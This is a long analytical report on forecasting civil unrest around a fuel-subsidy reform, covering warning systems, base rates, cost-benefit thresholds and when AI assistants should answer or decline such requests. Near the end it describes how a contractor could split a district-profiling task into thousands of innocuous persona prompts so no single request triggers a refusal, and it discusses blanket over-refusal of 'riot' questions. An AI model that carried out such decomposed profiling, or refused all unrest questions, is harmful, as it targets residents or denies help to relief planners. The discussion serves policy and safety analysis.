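In June 2013, the bus fare in Brazil rose from 3 reais to 3.20. The protests that followed eventually drew millions of people, whose complaints soon included corruption and police brutality. EMBERS did not forecast the start of the protests, but it did forecast their growth to the peak and their spread to other cities. About 68% of its warnings came from the planned protest model. On 26 June, EMBERS issued a warning, and the next day about 5,000 protesters clashed with police near a football stadium in Fortaleza.

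Another success involved a problem similar to the ministry's. In February 2015, Colombian truckers went on strike over high fuel prices, freight rates and labour rights. The strike lasted about a month and cost the economy around $300 million. EMBERS detected the strike from the beginning but overestimated the number of protests on 11 and 12 February.

Mexicans began protesting after police opened fire on a group of students in September 2014 and 43 of the students went missing. The forecasting system EMBERS predicted the first rise in protests about three days ahead. It also predicted a nationwide event for 1 December, but not which cities would take part or how enormous the protests would be. Protesters had chosen that date, the anniversary of the president's inauguration, and EMBERS missed these details because it didn't recognise their shorthand for it, "#1Dmx".

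In March 2015, about a million Brazilians demonstrated against their president. EMBERS detected the beginning of the protests but not their sudden growth. The team had recently switched to new date-recognition software that did not support Portuguese, and had tried to add the language by translating the Spanish rules. The switch made the planned protest model much worse in Brazil, so the system's earlier success there did not indicate how well the new version would perform.

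Muthiah and colleagues classify protests by whether the cause and date are known in advance. Planned protests, where both are known, were the largest and most significant in their data, and EMBERS could forecast them by finding the announcements. When people are angry but no date is set, a forecaster has to guess which event will trigger a protest, which is difficult because events such as bus fare increases often happen without causing an uprising.

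This limits what a system like EMBERS could do for the ministry. Nobody can call a march against a decision that officials have kept secret, so the system would have nothing to find until the announcement. After that, it could be very useful. If the drivers' union calls a strike for the following Tuesday, software that reads thousands of posts in several languages can help the ministry notice, without having to simulate how drivers feel.

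### ViEWS and ACLED

The best-known current systems forecast armed conflict. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) developed ViEWS, which predicts conflict deaths for countries and for small squares on a map, using data that includes past conflict and protests. In its latest prediction challenge, outside teams predicted the number of deaths and how uncertain each prediction was. PRIO (2024) reports that 13 teams entered 23 models.

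The VIEWS challenge is a good example of how to test forecasts. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) set out the task before the forecast period began. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), teams submitted their predictions for the twelve months from July 2024 by the end of June, and the organisers stored them securely. Nobody could adjust a model after seeing the outcome. A public website was to update the scores every month. The German foreign ministry helped pay for the challenge.

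An earlier ViEWS competition showed how hard it is to predict change. Entrants had to predict changes in the number of deaths rather than the number itself, so they could not score well just by knowing where the wars were. One entry, *Predicting (de-)escalation of sub-national violence using gradient boosting* (2022), performed slightly worse than the organisers' baseline model and worse than most other entries.

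ACLED, an organisation that records political violence and protests around the world, released its Conflict Alert System (CAST) in March 2023. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system now updates its forecasts every week. It predicts the number of violent events in each province over six four-week periods, based on recent events, population, infant mortality and political institutions. It also gives a high and a low estimate, based on the errors its model would have made in the past.

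CAST forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians. It uses protests and riots as inputs but doesn't forecast them, so a low CAST forecast for the capital wouldn't help the ministry predict a march over fuel prices. ACLED publishes accuracy figures for earlier forecasts and shows each new forecast next to the area's recent average. A buyer should first ask whether the forecasts have been more accurate than that average, which ACLED doesn't report in its methodology.

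### Language models as forecasters

An official could also ask a language model directly whether unrest is coming. Published tests have mostly had older models forecast armed conflict, not protests, and the results are poor.

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) asked GPT-4 to classify the coming month in each of five countries as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time for Sudan, 47% for Iran, 41% for Israel, 27% for Ethiopia and 17% for Somalia. The Sudan result is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because GPT-4's scores there are exactly those of a forecaster that gives the same answer every month. Giving the model retrieved data did not improve its accuracy for any country.

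Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, included simple rules in the comparison. The task was to predict whether deaths in a country's armed conflict would rise to more than 130% of their recent level over the next 30 days. The test covered 22 countries and 660 cases, of which 132 were escalations. Nemkova's results for different groups of countries combine to give these totals:

| Forecaster | Precision | Recall |
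|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | 20% | 100% |
| Predict escalation if deaths are already rising fast | 29% | 33% |
| Statistical model using recent violence | 30% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, given only the country and dates | 24% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, given only the country and dates | 25% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, also given recent event counts | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, also given recent event counts | 16% | 18% |

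The language models' predictions seemed to depend on the country rather than the month. In the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage relative to the amount of conflict, including Myanmar and Somalia, Llama predicted escalation every time. In the four with the most coverage, GPT-4o never predicted escalation, so it missed all five that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023.

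The comparison put the language models at a greater disadvantage than Nemkova suggests. In the first test, they had no information about recent violence, while the statistical model did. In the second, they had the number of events in three earlier months but not the number of deaths, the quantity they had to predict. Still, extra information made both models worse overall, which is worrying. Newer models may well do better, as GPT-6 Astra did in forecasting the results of economic studies, but a ministry should see them tested on unrest before relying on them.

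A language model can also be useful without being the best forecaster. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four models on 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a market, a group of people or a statistical model. They scored each forecast by its squared error, so a 70% forecast for an event that happened would score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The best language model's average error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts. But combining the language models' answers with the existing forecasts, using weights based on past performance, reduced the error by 3.35%.

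The models improved the existing forecast about twice as much when they answered without seeing it. An analyst should therefore ask for the model's estimate before showing it anyone else's. Only a small share of the questions concerned political violence or protest, so the ministry can't assume the same improvement on a forecast of unrest.

### What has been predictable and what has not

Computer forecasts have been most successful at ranking places by risk, largely because violence tends to return to the same places. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tested HydraNet, a model that uses only where and when past conflicts occurred. HydraNet was better than the 2020 version of ViEWS at predicting where violence would occur, even though ViEWS also had geographic and other data. Protests may follow a similar pattern. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), a paper on forecasting roadblocks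 in Bolivia, cites work by Hlatshwayo and Redl, who trained models on hundreds of indicators to predict unrest a year ahead. Past unrest was one of the best predictors, along with food-price inflation and the spread of mobile phones.

Forecasts can also improve on the simple rule where trouble is already under way. The models in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) predicted conflict up to a year ahead better than benchmarks based on past conflict, but the gains came mainly from regions that already had conflict. EMBERS similarly missed the start of the uprising in Brazil but then tracked it well.

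First outbreaks are much harder to forecast, and the ministry is asking about one. The Political Instability Task Force's model correctly predicted 18 of 21, but only by issuing 251 warnings, each covering an entire country for a year. Warnings that broad can help a government decide which embassies need more staff, but they can't help a finance ministry anticipate a crowd outside its building next month.

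Exact dates have been predictable mainly when protesters announced them. The size of unrest has been hard to predict even in places with a long history of violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The ViEWS model predicted more than seven deaths in 19 map squares, but only 7 squares had that many. Its forecast resembled a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. A newer model that searches for similar patterns in past data predicted 8 such squares. This kind of error can therefore be reduced, though one border over six months is a small test.

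### The missing test of simulated populations

There appears to be no published case of a simulated population, whether in an agent-based model or played by language models, forecasting real unrest in advance and having the forecast independently scored. Models like Epstein's have reproduced some patterns of past disorder, which isn't the same as predicting the next outbreak. Some researchers working on ICEWS built agent-based models of whole countries, but there seems to be no public score of how well those models, on their own, forecast future events.

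In 2010, the journal *Nature* asked scientists for predictions about the next decade. Peter Turchin, who studies long historical cycles, submitted one based on a computational model of the pressures behind instability. DeFranco (2020) reports in *A perfect storm* that Turchin predicted extreme instability in 2020, and that a follow-up analysis published in June 2020 found a dramatic rise in unrest in the United States and western Europe.

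Turchin deserves credit for making the prediction publicly ten years in advance. But it was a single forecast with a loosely defined outcome, and he co-wrote the analysis that judged it a success. The 2020 protests also followed a pandemic and a police officer's killing of George Floyd, neither of which the model could have predicted. Turchin's defenders can fairly reply that the model predicted the social pressures behind the unrest, not the events that triggered it. Even if the forecast succeeded, it would not show that simulating individual citizens can predict unrest, because the model represented pressures on society as a whole.

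Supporters of simulation have a good argument for trying it. A system that extrapolates from past events can't compare two policies that nobody has announced, such as ending a subsidy at once or phasing it out over a year. A simulation can at least represent the difference, though this doesn't show that its answer to the ministry's question would be right.

Suppliers could test this without waiting for a government to take a risk. They could copy the ViEWS challenge and submit sealed monthly forecasts of protests in ten countries, with dates, cities and probabilities. An outside scorer would compare these with forecasts based on the previous three months' protest rate and with those of a system like EMBERS. In countries with hundreds of protests a month, a year would provide plenty of evidence about ordinary protests. Large cuts to fuel subsidies are much rarer, so it would take several years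 to learn whether a simulation can predict how people react to them.

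## Deciding whether to act on a warning of unrest

Suppose the ministry's forecasting system has a good record, and it flags the port district for unrest a week before the fuel subsidy ends. Before postponing the announcement or sending in police, officials need to know how likely unrest there is, which the flag alone doesn't show.

### How often a warning comes true

Take a system that catches 80% of outbreaks and wrongly flags 10% of quiet weeks. The ministry runs it on 50 districts for 20 weeks, which makes 1,000 district-weeks, and unrest breaks out in 20 of them:

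| | Unrest | No unrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No warning | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 warnings, or 14%, come true. An official who has heard that the system catches 80% of outbreaks could easily think the port district has an 80% chance of a riot. False alarms outnumber correct warnings because there are 49 quiet weeks for every violent one. The warning is still informative, since it raises the chance of unrest from 2% to 14%, and the chance falls to about 0.5% in a district without one.

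The same system is far more useful where unrest is common. If 200 of the 1,000 district-weeks had unrest, the system would give 160 correct warnings and 80 false ones, so 67% of its warnings would be correct.

Base rates for armed conflict vary even more. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) puts the monthly risk of new fighting at close to 40% just after a conflict ends, but at about 0.2% after ten years of peace. Overall, conflict follows about 3% of peaceful months, so a government that intervened everywhere would act on about 33 false alarms for every real outbreak. When the paper's model, which uses news reports and past conflict, was used to choose countries, an outbreak followed 16% of interventions.

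The ministry also has to choose a base rate that fits its situation. At 25%, the rate of protest after past price rises in the earlier example, about 73% of this system's warnings would come true if its error rates stayed the same. But those rates could change. When the subsidy ends, people everywhere will complain about fuel prices, and software that reads their posts might flag every district.

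### Which measures of accuracy to ask for

Overall accuracy isn't a useful measure here, just as it wasn't for the Political Instability Task Force's model. This system is right in 90% of cases, but predicting "no unrest" every week would be right in 98%.

Officials should ask for precision and recall together, because a supplier can raise one and lower the other by changing the threshold for a warning. Flagging every district every week gives a recall of 100% but a precision of 2%. If the supplier flags only the most obvious case, precision might be 100%, but recall would be 5%.

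British police underreacted to one warning of unrest and overreacted to another within about a week in 2024, according to evidence from senior officers in the Home Affairs Committee's *Summer 2024 disorder* (2025). On 30 July, the day after three girls were murdered in Southport, officers there were preparing for a vigil. Online posts had called people to gather, but they named ten locations and three dates. One post had 23 likes, and 100 people had said they would attend, which would normally justify sending a community officer. About 70 people left the vigil for a mosque, and violence began within seven minutes of their arrival. The following week, Telegram posts named 15 protest sites in London. Most of the protests were fictitious, but the Metropolitan Police felt it "could not take the chance of not resourcing it".

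No threshold would have avoided both mistakes, so someone has to decide which is worse. *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (2024), which includes an early-warning tool for protests in Pakistan, leaves the threshold to others. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015), a study of financial crises, derives it from how the policymaker weighs missed crises against false alarms. The ministry should make that judgement itself, because a supplier that sets the threshold is deciding for the ministry which mistake is worse.

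If the system gives probabilities, officials should also check its calibration and its Brier score, which is the average squared error of its forecasts. Lower scores are better. Here are the scores for four ways of forecasting the 1,000 district-weeks in the table:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% after a warning, 0% otherwise | 0.067 |
| 0% every time | 0.0200 |
| 2% every time (the base rate) | 0.0196 |
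| 14% after a warning, 0.5% otherwise | 0.0177 |

The last score is

(16 × 0.86² + 98 × 0.14² + 4 × 0.995² + 882 × 0.005²) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0177

The first and last rows use the same warnings, but confusing recall with probability makes the forecast over three times worse than giving the base rate. All the scores look small because unrest is rare. A supplier could present a score of 0.02 as almost perfect, so officials should always ask for the base rate's score on the same cases. Here the system improves on that score by about 10%.

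### Weighing the cost of acting

The ministry should act when the probability of unrest (p) exceeds the cost of acting (C) divided by the loss that acting would avoid (L):

p > C / L

Few measures always work, so L is the damage from a riot multiplied by the share of riots that the measure would prevent. With invented figures and a riot that does 10 million of damage, the thresholds might look like this:

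| Measure in one district | Cost | Share of riots prevented | Loss avoided | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening talks with the drivers' union | 50,000 | 10% | 1 million | 5% |
| Delaying the announcement by a few days | 100,000 | 10% | 1 million | 10% |
| A week of night curfews | 3 million | 50% | 5 million | 60% |

A 14% chance of unrest justifies the talks and the delay but not the curfew. The talks would still be worthwhile if they prevented only one riot in twenty, because the chance of unrest needed to justify them would rise only to 10%. A forecast is worth paying for only if it could change what officials do. If large protests follow a quarter of price rises, for example, the ministry should open talks without waiting for a warning.

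Mueller and Rauh applied the same reasoning to armed conflict. They assumed that an intervention costs $1 billion a month and that a conflict does $100 billion of damage. If interventions work one time in four, the rule gives a threshold of 4%, and the cheapest threshold for their model's forecasts from 2005 to 2020 was 4.7%. If interventions work only one time in twenty, both thresholds rise to about 20%, and the number of interventions worldwide falls from about 25 a month to about 10.

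These figures were illustrative, and the researchers say that good estimates of what prevention costs and achieves are hard to find. The least certain number in the calculation can therefore change the threshold fivefold. Officials should try several values for it and be wary of any measure that is worthwhile only at the most optimistic value.

Governments should set the thresholds for acting on a warning before the first one arrives, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a decision already made. OCHA (2022), the UN's humanitarian office, describes pilot schemes that release aid money when a forecast passes a preset level. The pilots then covered only climate events and disease outbreaks, and OCHA considered conflict much harder to predict.

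### When other people bear the cost

At a 67% chance of unrest, the rule would favour the curfew, but it adds up losses regardless of who bears them. Shop owners whose windows stay intact would benefit, while a minibus driver who works evenings would lose a week's income despite doing nothing wrong. The ministry can also understate the losses from a curfew by counting only police overtime and leaving out lost wages, missed medical care and the loss of freedom. Compensating people for lost income would shift part of the loss to the government, but no payment would make it fair to confine people who were never going to take part in the unrest.

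If only 14% of warnings came true and the government imposed a curfew after every one, 98 of the 114 curfews would be in districts that would have stayed quiet anyway.

Arrests are even harder to justify, because the forecast is about a district rather than any person in it. Suppose 500 of the port district's 100,000 adults would join a riot. If the riot were certain, a randomly chosen adult would have a 0.5% chance of taking part. With a 14% chance of a riot, that falls to 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. Arresting the organisers of a march instead would not solve the problem, because organising a march doesn't make someone a rioter, and the organisers are the people the ministry most needs to talk to.

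### Responses that provoke unrest

A harsh response can also cause the unrest it was meant to prevent. Suppose a curfew prevents half of the riots that would have happened but provokes riots in a tenth of the districts that would have stayed quiet. Across the 114 warnings, it prevents 8 riots and causes about 10, so the country has more riots than if the government had done nothing. With the higher base rate and 240 warnings, the same curfew prevents 80 riots and causes 8. Choosing a response that does no harm is therefore more important when a system gives more false alarms.

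Football policing provides some evidence that the response matters. In *Tackling football hooliganism*, Stott, Adang and colleagues (2008) studied England fans at the 2004 European championship in Portugal and attributed the lack of disorder largely to low-key policing. According to Times Higher Education's *Softly, softly is the way to defuse the madding crowd*, one Portuguese force declined to work with the researchers and kept to traditional methods. Two riots happened at matches it policed, and none happened in areas policed by the force that used the low-key approach. The evidence is encouraging but weak, since nobody assigned the methods at random and differences between the towns or the fans could easily explain the two riots.

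Even a measure that seems mild can go wrong. In April 2015, tension was high in Baltimore after Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died from injuries suffered in police custody. Police agencies received intelligence about a possible uprising and decided together to divert buses from the transport hub at Mondawmin Mall. Baltimore magazine (2015) reports that they wanted to protect transit staff and passengers and reduce the risk of escalation. High school students gathered at the hub with no way home, and many people believe this helped spark the riot that followed.

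Diverting a few buses in Baltimore would have passed almost any cost-benefit test that ignored the risk of provoking a riot. But the intelligence may have been right, in which case a riot might have broken out anyway. Sun, Tyson and Ritter (2024) count protest as backlash against repression only if it would not have happened without the repression. By a similar standard, nobody can prove that the diversion caused the riot.

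Warnings can bring people onto the streets even if the authorities do nothing. After the Telegram posts in 2024, 10,000 people gathered in Waltham Forest, in north-east London, to oppose a protest that the Metropolitan Police said was never going to happen.

### Scoring a forecast that people acted on

If officials respond to the 114 warnings with talks that prevent half of the riots, only 8 warnings come true, and the system's precision falls from 14% to 7%. An auditor might then recommend cancelling the system just when it has become useful. The curfew that prevents 8 riots and causes 10 would instead raise precision to about 16%, making the system look slightly better because the curfew caused more riots than it prevented.

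Medicine has the same problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to patients whom a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die soonest, so they get no radiotherapy, although their tumours respond best to it. They then die even sooner, which makes the model look more accurate. The paper also proves, for a simplified case, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed patients' outcomes. Similarly, if a warning system stays perfectly calibrated after the ministry's officials begin responding to its warnings, their responses may be having no effect.

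The British figures on unrest in summer 2024 are hard to interpret. Police learned of about 800 planned events over two weeks, but only 250 took place and about 30 turned into disorder. Ben-Julian Harrington, who coordinated the national response, credited much of this to early contact with local communities, but he also said that many of the events were fictitious. The totals don't show how many of the roughly 770 events that didn't lead to disorder police defused, how many would have been peaceful anyway and how many were fictitious.

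Past responses also distort the records that modellers use to build new systems. Ritter and Conrad point out in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* that when a curfew or a ban on gatherings works, the record contains the restriction but not the protest it prevented. A model trained on that record could treat a tense district as calm. People who protest despite a ban are also likely to be unusually determined, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what others would do if there were no ban.

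The ministry can reduce these problems by recording each forecast before anyone responds to it, along with what officials then did. For a cheap and harmless measure, such as opening local talks, it could also run an experiment. With 200 warnings, it could open talks in a random half of the cases. If talks halve the risk, it should expect about 7 outbreaks in the 100 cases with talks and 14 in the 100 without. That difference of 7 percentage points has a typical chance error of 4.3 points, so even 200 warnings would provide only suggestive evidence. The ministry shouldn't test curfews this way, and it shouldn't withhold protection from a place where it has specific evidence of an attack.

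### Knowing the risk without knowing the remedy

Even with a perfectly calibrated forecast, the ministry would still have to work out what to do about the port district. Forecasters look for anything that reliably comes before unrest, whether or not it is a cause. In Mueller and Rauh's model, the best predictor is the time since the last death in armed conflict, which no policy can change. News stories about trade and the economy also become less common before conflict breaks out, but printing more of them wouldn't prevent it.

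Real causes can be poor predictors, too. Changes in commodity prices are central to recent research on why conflicts start, yet adding the prices of 60 commodities to the model didn't consistently improve its forecasts. A ministry that dismissed fuel prices because they added little to a forecast could be ignoring a cause of unrest that it can change.

Britain's Foreign Office has a model that combines conflict forecasts with the costs and benefits of intervening, according to the Janeway Institute's *Dynamic early warning of conflict*. To use such a model, officials must state how well they expect an intervention to work, which they might otherwise leave vague. The model's results still depend on evidence about what interventions achieve.

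For the fuel reform, the ministry needs evidence of how much its response would change the risk of unrest. Suppose the port district has a 14% chance of unrest because people there have rioted before and many young men have no work. Cash payments might lower the risk, or they might do nothing because the money goes to older heads of households. The ministry could learn more by starting the payments early in some randomly chosen districts than by buying a more accurate forecast of where unrest is likely.

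## When an AI system should answer, narrow or refuse a request

Anyone can ask a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini which districts will riot when a fuel subsidy ends, so an official doesn't have to buy a warning system to get a forecast. The person asking might be an analyst at the finance ministry, a relief worker, a student or a police commander who wants to prevent a march. The model usually has only the text of the request to go on, so its developer has to decide in advance which requests it should answer, answer in part or refuse.

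### Two reasons to decline

A simulated population can do harm because it is wrong or because it is right. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point out that an untested simulation can mislead well-meaning officials, while an accurate one can help people with bad intentions. They give two examples of the same simulation put to opposite uses:

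| People in the simulation | Helpful use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| The crowd at a large event | Finding weak points in an evacuation plan before an emergency | Planning an attack that causes as much disruption as possible |
| Immigrants in a country | Comparing how support policies affect work, schooling, housing and health care | Working out how to deport as many people as possible, or justifying unequal treatment of some nationalities |

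Researchers call technology that can be used for both good and harm dual-use. Better testing removes one reason to decline a request, that the simulation may be wrong, but strengthens another, that it may help someone do harm. A simulation that predicts immigrants' reactions to raids no better than a guess is little help in planning raids, but a validated one could be a great help. A developer therefore can't treat a good accuracy score as permission to answer every question. A poor score doesn't make a harmful request safe either, since police who raid the wrong street because of a bad simulation still harm the people who live there.

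The two examples differ in how easily a model can tell good uses from bad ones. A city that wants to support immigrant families might ask which kind of help keeps children in school. An official planning deportations might ask how the same families would react to dawn raids. A model can answer the first question and refuse the second without knowing who is asking. In the large event example, the safety planner and the attacker both want to know which exit will jam first. A general assistant can still help a planner check an evacuation plan against ordinary principles of crowd safety, but only a service that checks who its users are should provide a detailed map of a particular stadium's weak points.

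Luo and colleagues attribute the difference between the good and bad uses to the power that institutions have over the people they simulate. This power changes how a model should treat a user's claim to be an official. A question about a dangerous dose of medicine is usually less worrying from a doctor, but a request for the names of protest organisers is more worrying from the head of the riot police, who could arrest them. A claim of official status can justify explaining a policy in more depth, but it should never justify helping to target people.

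### What the usage policies cover

Developers publish usage policies that tell customers what they may do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) don't mention simulated populations, so a ministry has to work out its position from rules on other subjects:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
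| Surveillance | No tracking of people's movements, messages or associations without consent | No monitoring or profiling with people's private or sensitive information unless they authorise it | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
| Policing | No predictive policing, and no suggestions about whom to investigate or arrest | Police, intelligence and national security uses need approval; no predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personal traits | No specific rule |
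| Politics | No discouraging legitimate political participation through deception or intimidation | No campaigning, lobbying, election interference or "demobilization activities" | No deceptive claims about government or democratic processes |
| High-stakes decisions | A qualified person must review most recommendations about individuals in areas such as public benefits | A human must review automated actions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to services | Humans must supervise automated decisions that seriously harm individual rights |
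| Exceptions | Contracts with some government customers can adjust the limits | OpenAI can approve particular partners and uses | Possible where large public benefits outweigh the harm |

Most of these rules protect identifiable people. Suppose the ministry used Claude to recommend rejecting one household's claim for fuel compensation. Under Anthropic's policy, a qualified person would have to review the recommendation, and the ministry would have to tell the household that AI was involved. If the ministry instead simulated 10,000 households and cut everyone's compensation based on the result, neither requirement would seem to apply, because the result isn't a recommendation about any particular person. A mistake in the simulation could still affect millions of people.

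The ban on predictive policing is also open to interpretation. Anthropic lists it as an example of targeting or tracking a person, but a forecast of unrest in the port district doesn't identify anyone. The company allows aggregated analysis as long as the customer doesn't use it for a banned purpose. Under these rules, a finance ministry could probably use the forecast to decide where to open talks with drivers, but a police force could not use it to decide whom to stop.

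The same distinction applies to a system like EMBERS, which searched public posts for signs of a coming protest. Counting complaints about fuel in each city is aggregated analysis, but following the organisers' accounts is tracking. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits using AI agents to monitor individuals' online activity without notifying them or getting their consent.

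OpenAI's rules on politics are stricter but harder to apply to a government. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use the company's models to summarise polls and analyse trends, but not to work out which message to send to which audience. A ministry's leaflet about fuel prices isn't campaigning under this definition, but it could be if it also urged people to re-elect the president. Neither document defines "demobilization activities". The phrase could plausibly cover an attempt to keep people away from a march, so a ministry with that aim should ask OpenAI before it starts.

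OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships come closest to stating both reasons to decline. They require AI to be "reliable enough for the purpose" and rule out using it to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights. A police force with a legitimate purpose could therefore still fail to get approval if the forecast isn't reliable enough. The finance ministry wouldn't face this test because the principles cover only national security and law enforcement.

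### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, a rule very close to OpenAI's. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban generally does not cover forecasts about places. The Act also prohibits manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm.

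The Act places heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include several systems used by police, systems that decide who qualifies for public benefits, and systems meant to influence how people vote. A simulation of how the public would react to a fuel reform probably falls outside these categories, but a system that used its output to decide which households get compensation could be high-risk. The Act doesn't mention simulated populations, and it exempts systems that governments use only for defence or national security.

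Developers should refuse to support some uses that the law permits. For example, a forecast of which district will protest may be legal in Europe because it concerns a place, but police officers who act on it will stop and search people there.

### How the developers instruct their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the model itself should respond, whereas usage policies tell customers what they may do. The October 2025 edition forbids models from helping to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but allows persuasion aimed at a broad audience. In one example, the model should refuse to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among British 18- to 25-year-olds by playing on their money worries. The rule applies regardless of the political cause, so the model should also refuse a ministry's request for a letter that plays on minibus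 drivers' fears to win their support for the reform.

When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to assume good intentions and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible, because a police commander could falsely claim to be planning disaster relief. The model may still ask a question that helps it give a better answer, such as "What decision will this inform?" when a ministry might need either a list of objections or an estimate of support.

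The Model Spec also ranks possible answers, from best to worst:

1. A confident answer that is right
2. A hedged answer that is right
3. No answer
4. A hedged answer that is wrong
5. A confident answer that is wrong

Under this ranking, a hedged wrong answer is still worse than no answer. Whether to answer therefore depends on how likely the model is to be right, and there is little evidence about that for forecasts of unrest. OpenAI says a model should express uncertainty when predicting the future, and take more care when the stakes are high. By default, though, the model should express that uncertainty in ordinary words rather than percentages or confidence intervals. "There might be some protests" doesn't help a ministry compare the probability of unrest with the cost of acting, so the official should explicitly ask for a probability range.

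OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the new version clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant here. For example, a user who asks for the date of a coming riot is assuming that a riot will happen.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also says Claude should not help persecute political dissidents, which it treats as an illegitimate use of power. When a request could be innocent or harmful, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send it and choosing the best response to all of them.

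Suppose 100 people send the same request, and five of them mean harm. Each of the other 95 gains one unit of benefit from an answer. If the request is for the history of protests after price rises, each of the five might do two units of harm, so answering everyone has a net benefit of 95 − 10, or 85. If the request is for a list of people likely to organise a march, each of the five might do 100 units of harm, so answering everyone has a net loss of 405. The figures are invented, but they show why a developer can reasonably treat the two requests differently even if most senders of both are harmless.

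### Whether models follow their instructions

AI models don't always follow their written instructions. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the responses, including its own. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test averaged fewer than three conversations per part, and these were everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model. A ministry can therefore learn very little from the overall score about how well a model follows any one rule.

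*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models from six developers, found weaknesses that average scores don't show. GPT-4.1 scored 79% overall but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models were relatively good at avoiding judgmental refusals. Anthropic's models followed their developer's rules most closely, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are mainly a reason to test the current ones.

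No published test appears to measure how models respond to requests for forecasts of public reaction or unrest. A developer could build one from pairs of similar requests, such as a relief worker asking where protests might block deliveries and a police officer asking where to make arrests before a march. The test should count both harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. It should also check whether a model that first gives a careful range will switch to a single figure, such as "23%", when the user keeps insisting on "just a number", since that would break a rule against unsupported figures.

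### What a refusal costs

If protests close the roads, hospitals can run out of medicine and shops out of food. A relief organisation that plans for this needs some idea of what might happen, and often can't afford a forecasting team. A model that refuses every question containing the word "riot" would deny help to the people trying to limit the damage.

A refusal can also send people to a worse tool. Anyone can download the public NetLogo version of Epstein's model, enter a guess about the government's legitimacy and watch a simulated riot. An official could do this without being reminded that Epstein never meant to forecast a particular riot. The official would be better informed by a language model that explained why nobody can give a reliable figure and described what happened after past price rises.

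Some evidence suggests that governments turn to other suppliers when a developer refuses a use. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites a report that American law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance. Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reports that OpenAI then came under scrutiny over its own Pentagon contract. It adds that earlier, when OpenAI still barred military use, the Pentagon had accessed its models through Microsoft, whose service was not subject to the same policies.

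These events weaken the case for relying on one company's policy, but they don't show that refusing is pointless. OpenAI says that its agreement with the Pentagon also rules out mass domestic surveillance, and that several other leading developers generally share this limit. If most suppliers refuse the same thing, a customer gains less by switching. Building a list of protest organisers with a worse tool also takes more time and people, some of whom may object.

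A rule applied to each conversation separately can also miss simulated populations. Suppose a police contractor wants to rank 50 districts by their residents' willingness to riot. It writes 200 personas for each district and sends the model 10,000 separate prompts, each asking one persona how they feel about fuel prices and whether they would join friends at a protest. Every prompt looks like harmless role-play. The ranking appears only when the contractor's own program adds up the answers, so the model never gets a request it could recognise and refuse. The company that runs the simulation platform has to apply the rule, because it can see the personas, the districts and the combined results. Developers can also look for such patterns across an account.

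### What happens to a caveat

The case for answering with a warning depends on the warning reaching whoever makes the decision. Suppose an analyst asks a model how likely a large protest is and gets the answer "somewhere between 10% and 50%, and nobody has tested this method on protests". The analyst summarises this as the midpoint, "about 30%", and the minister's briefing then refers to "a 30% risk of riots". Although nobody has lied, the minister sees neither the range nor the warning, and reads about riots instead of a large protest.

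Axios has already reported Aaru's simulated findings without labelling them as simulated. Luo and colleagues warn that even an output everyone accepts as provisional can gain authority once it enters an official record, and later modellers may then use it as a baseline. This is a strong argument for withholding a figure that has no evidence behind it, because people who reuse the figure may drop its caveats.

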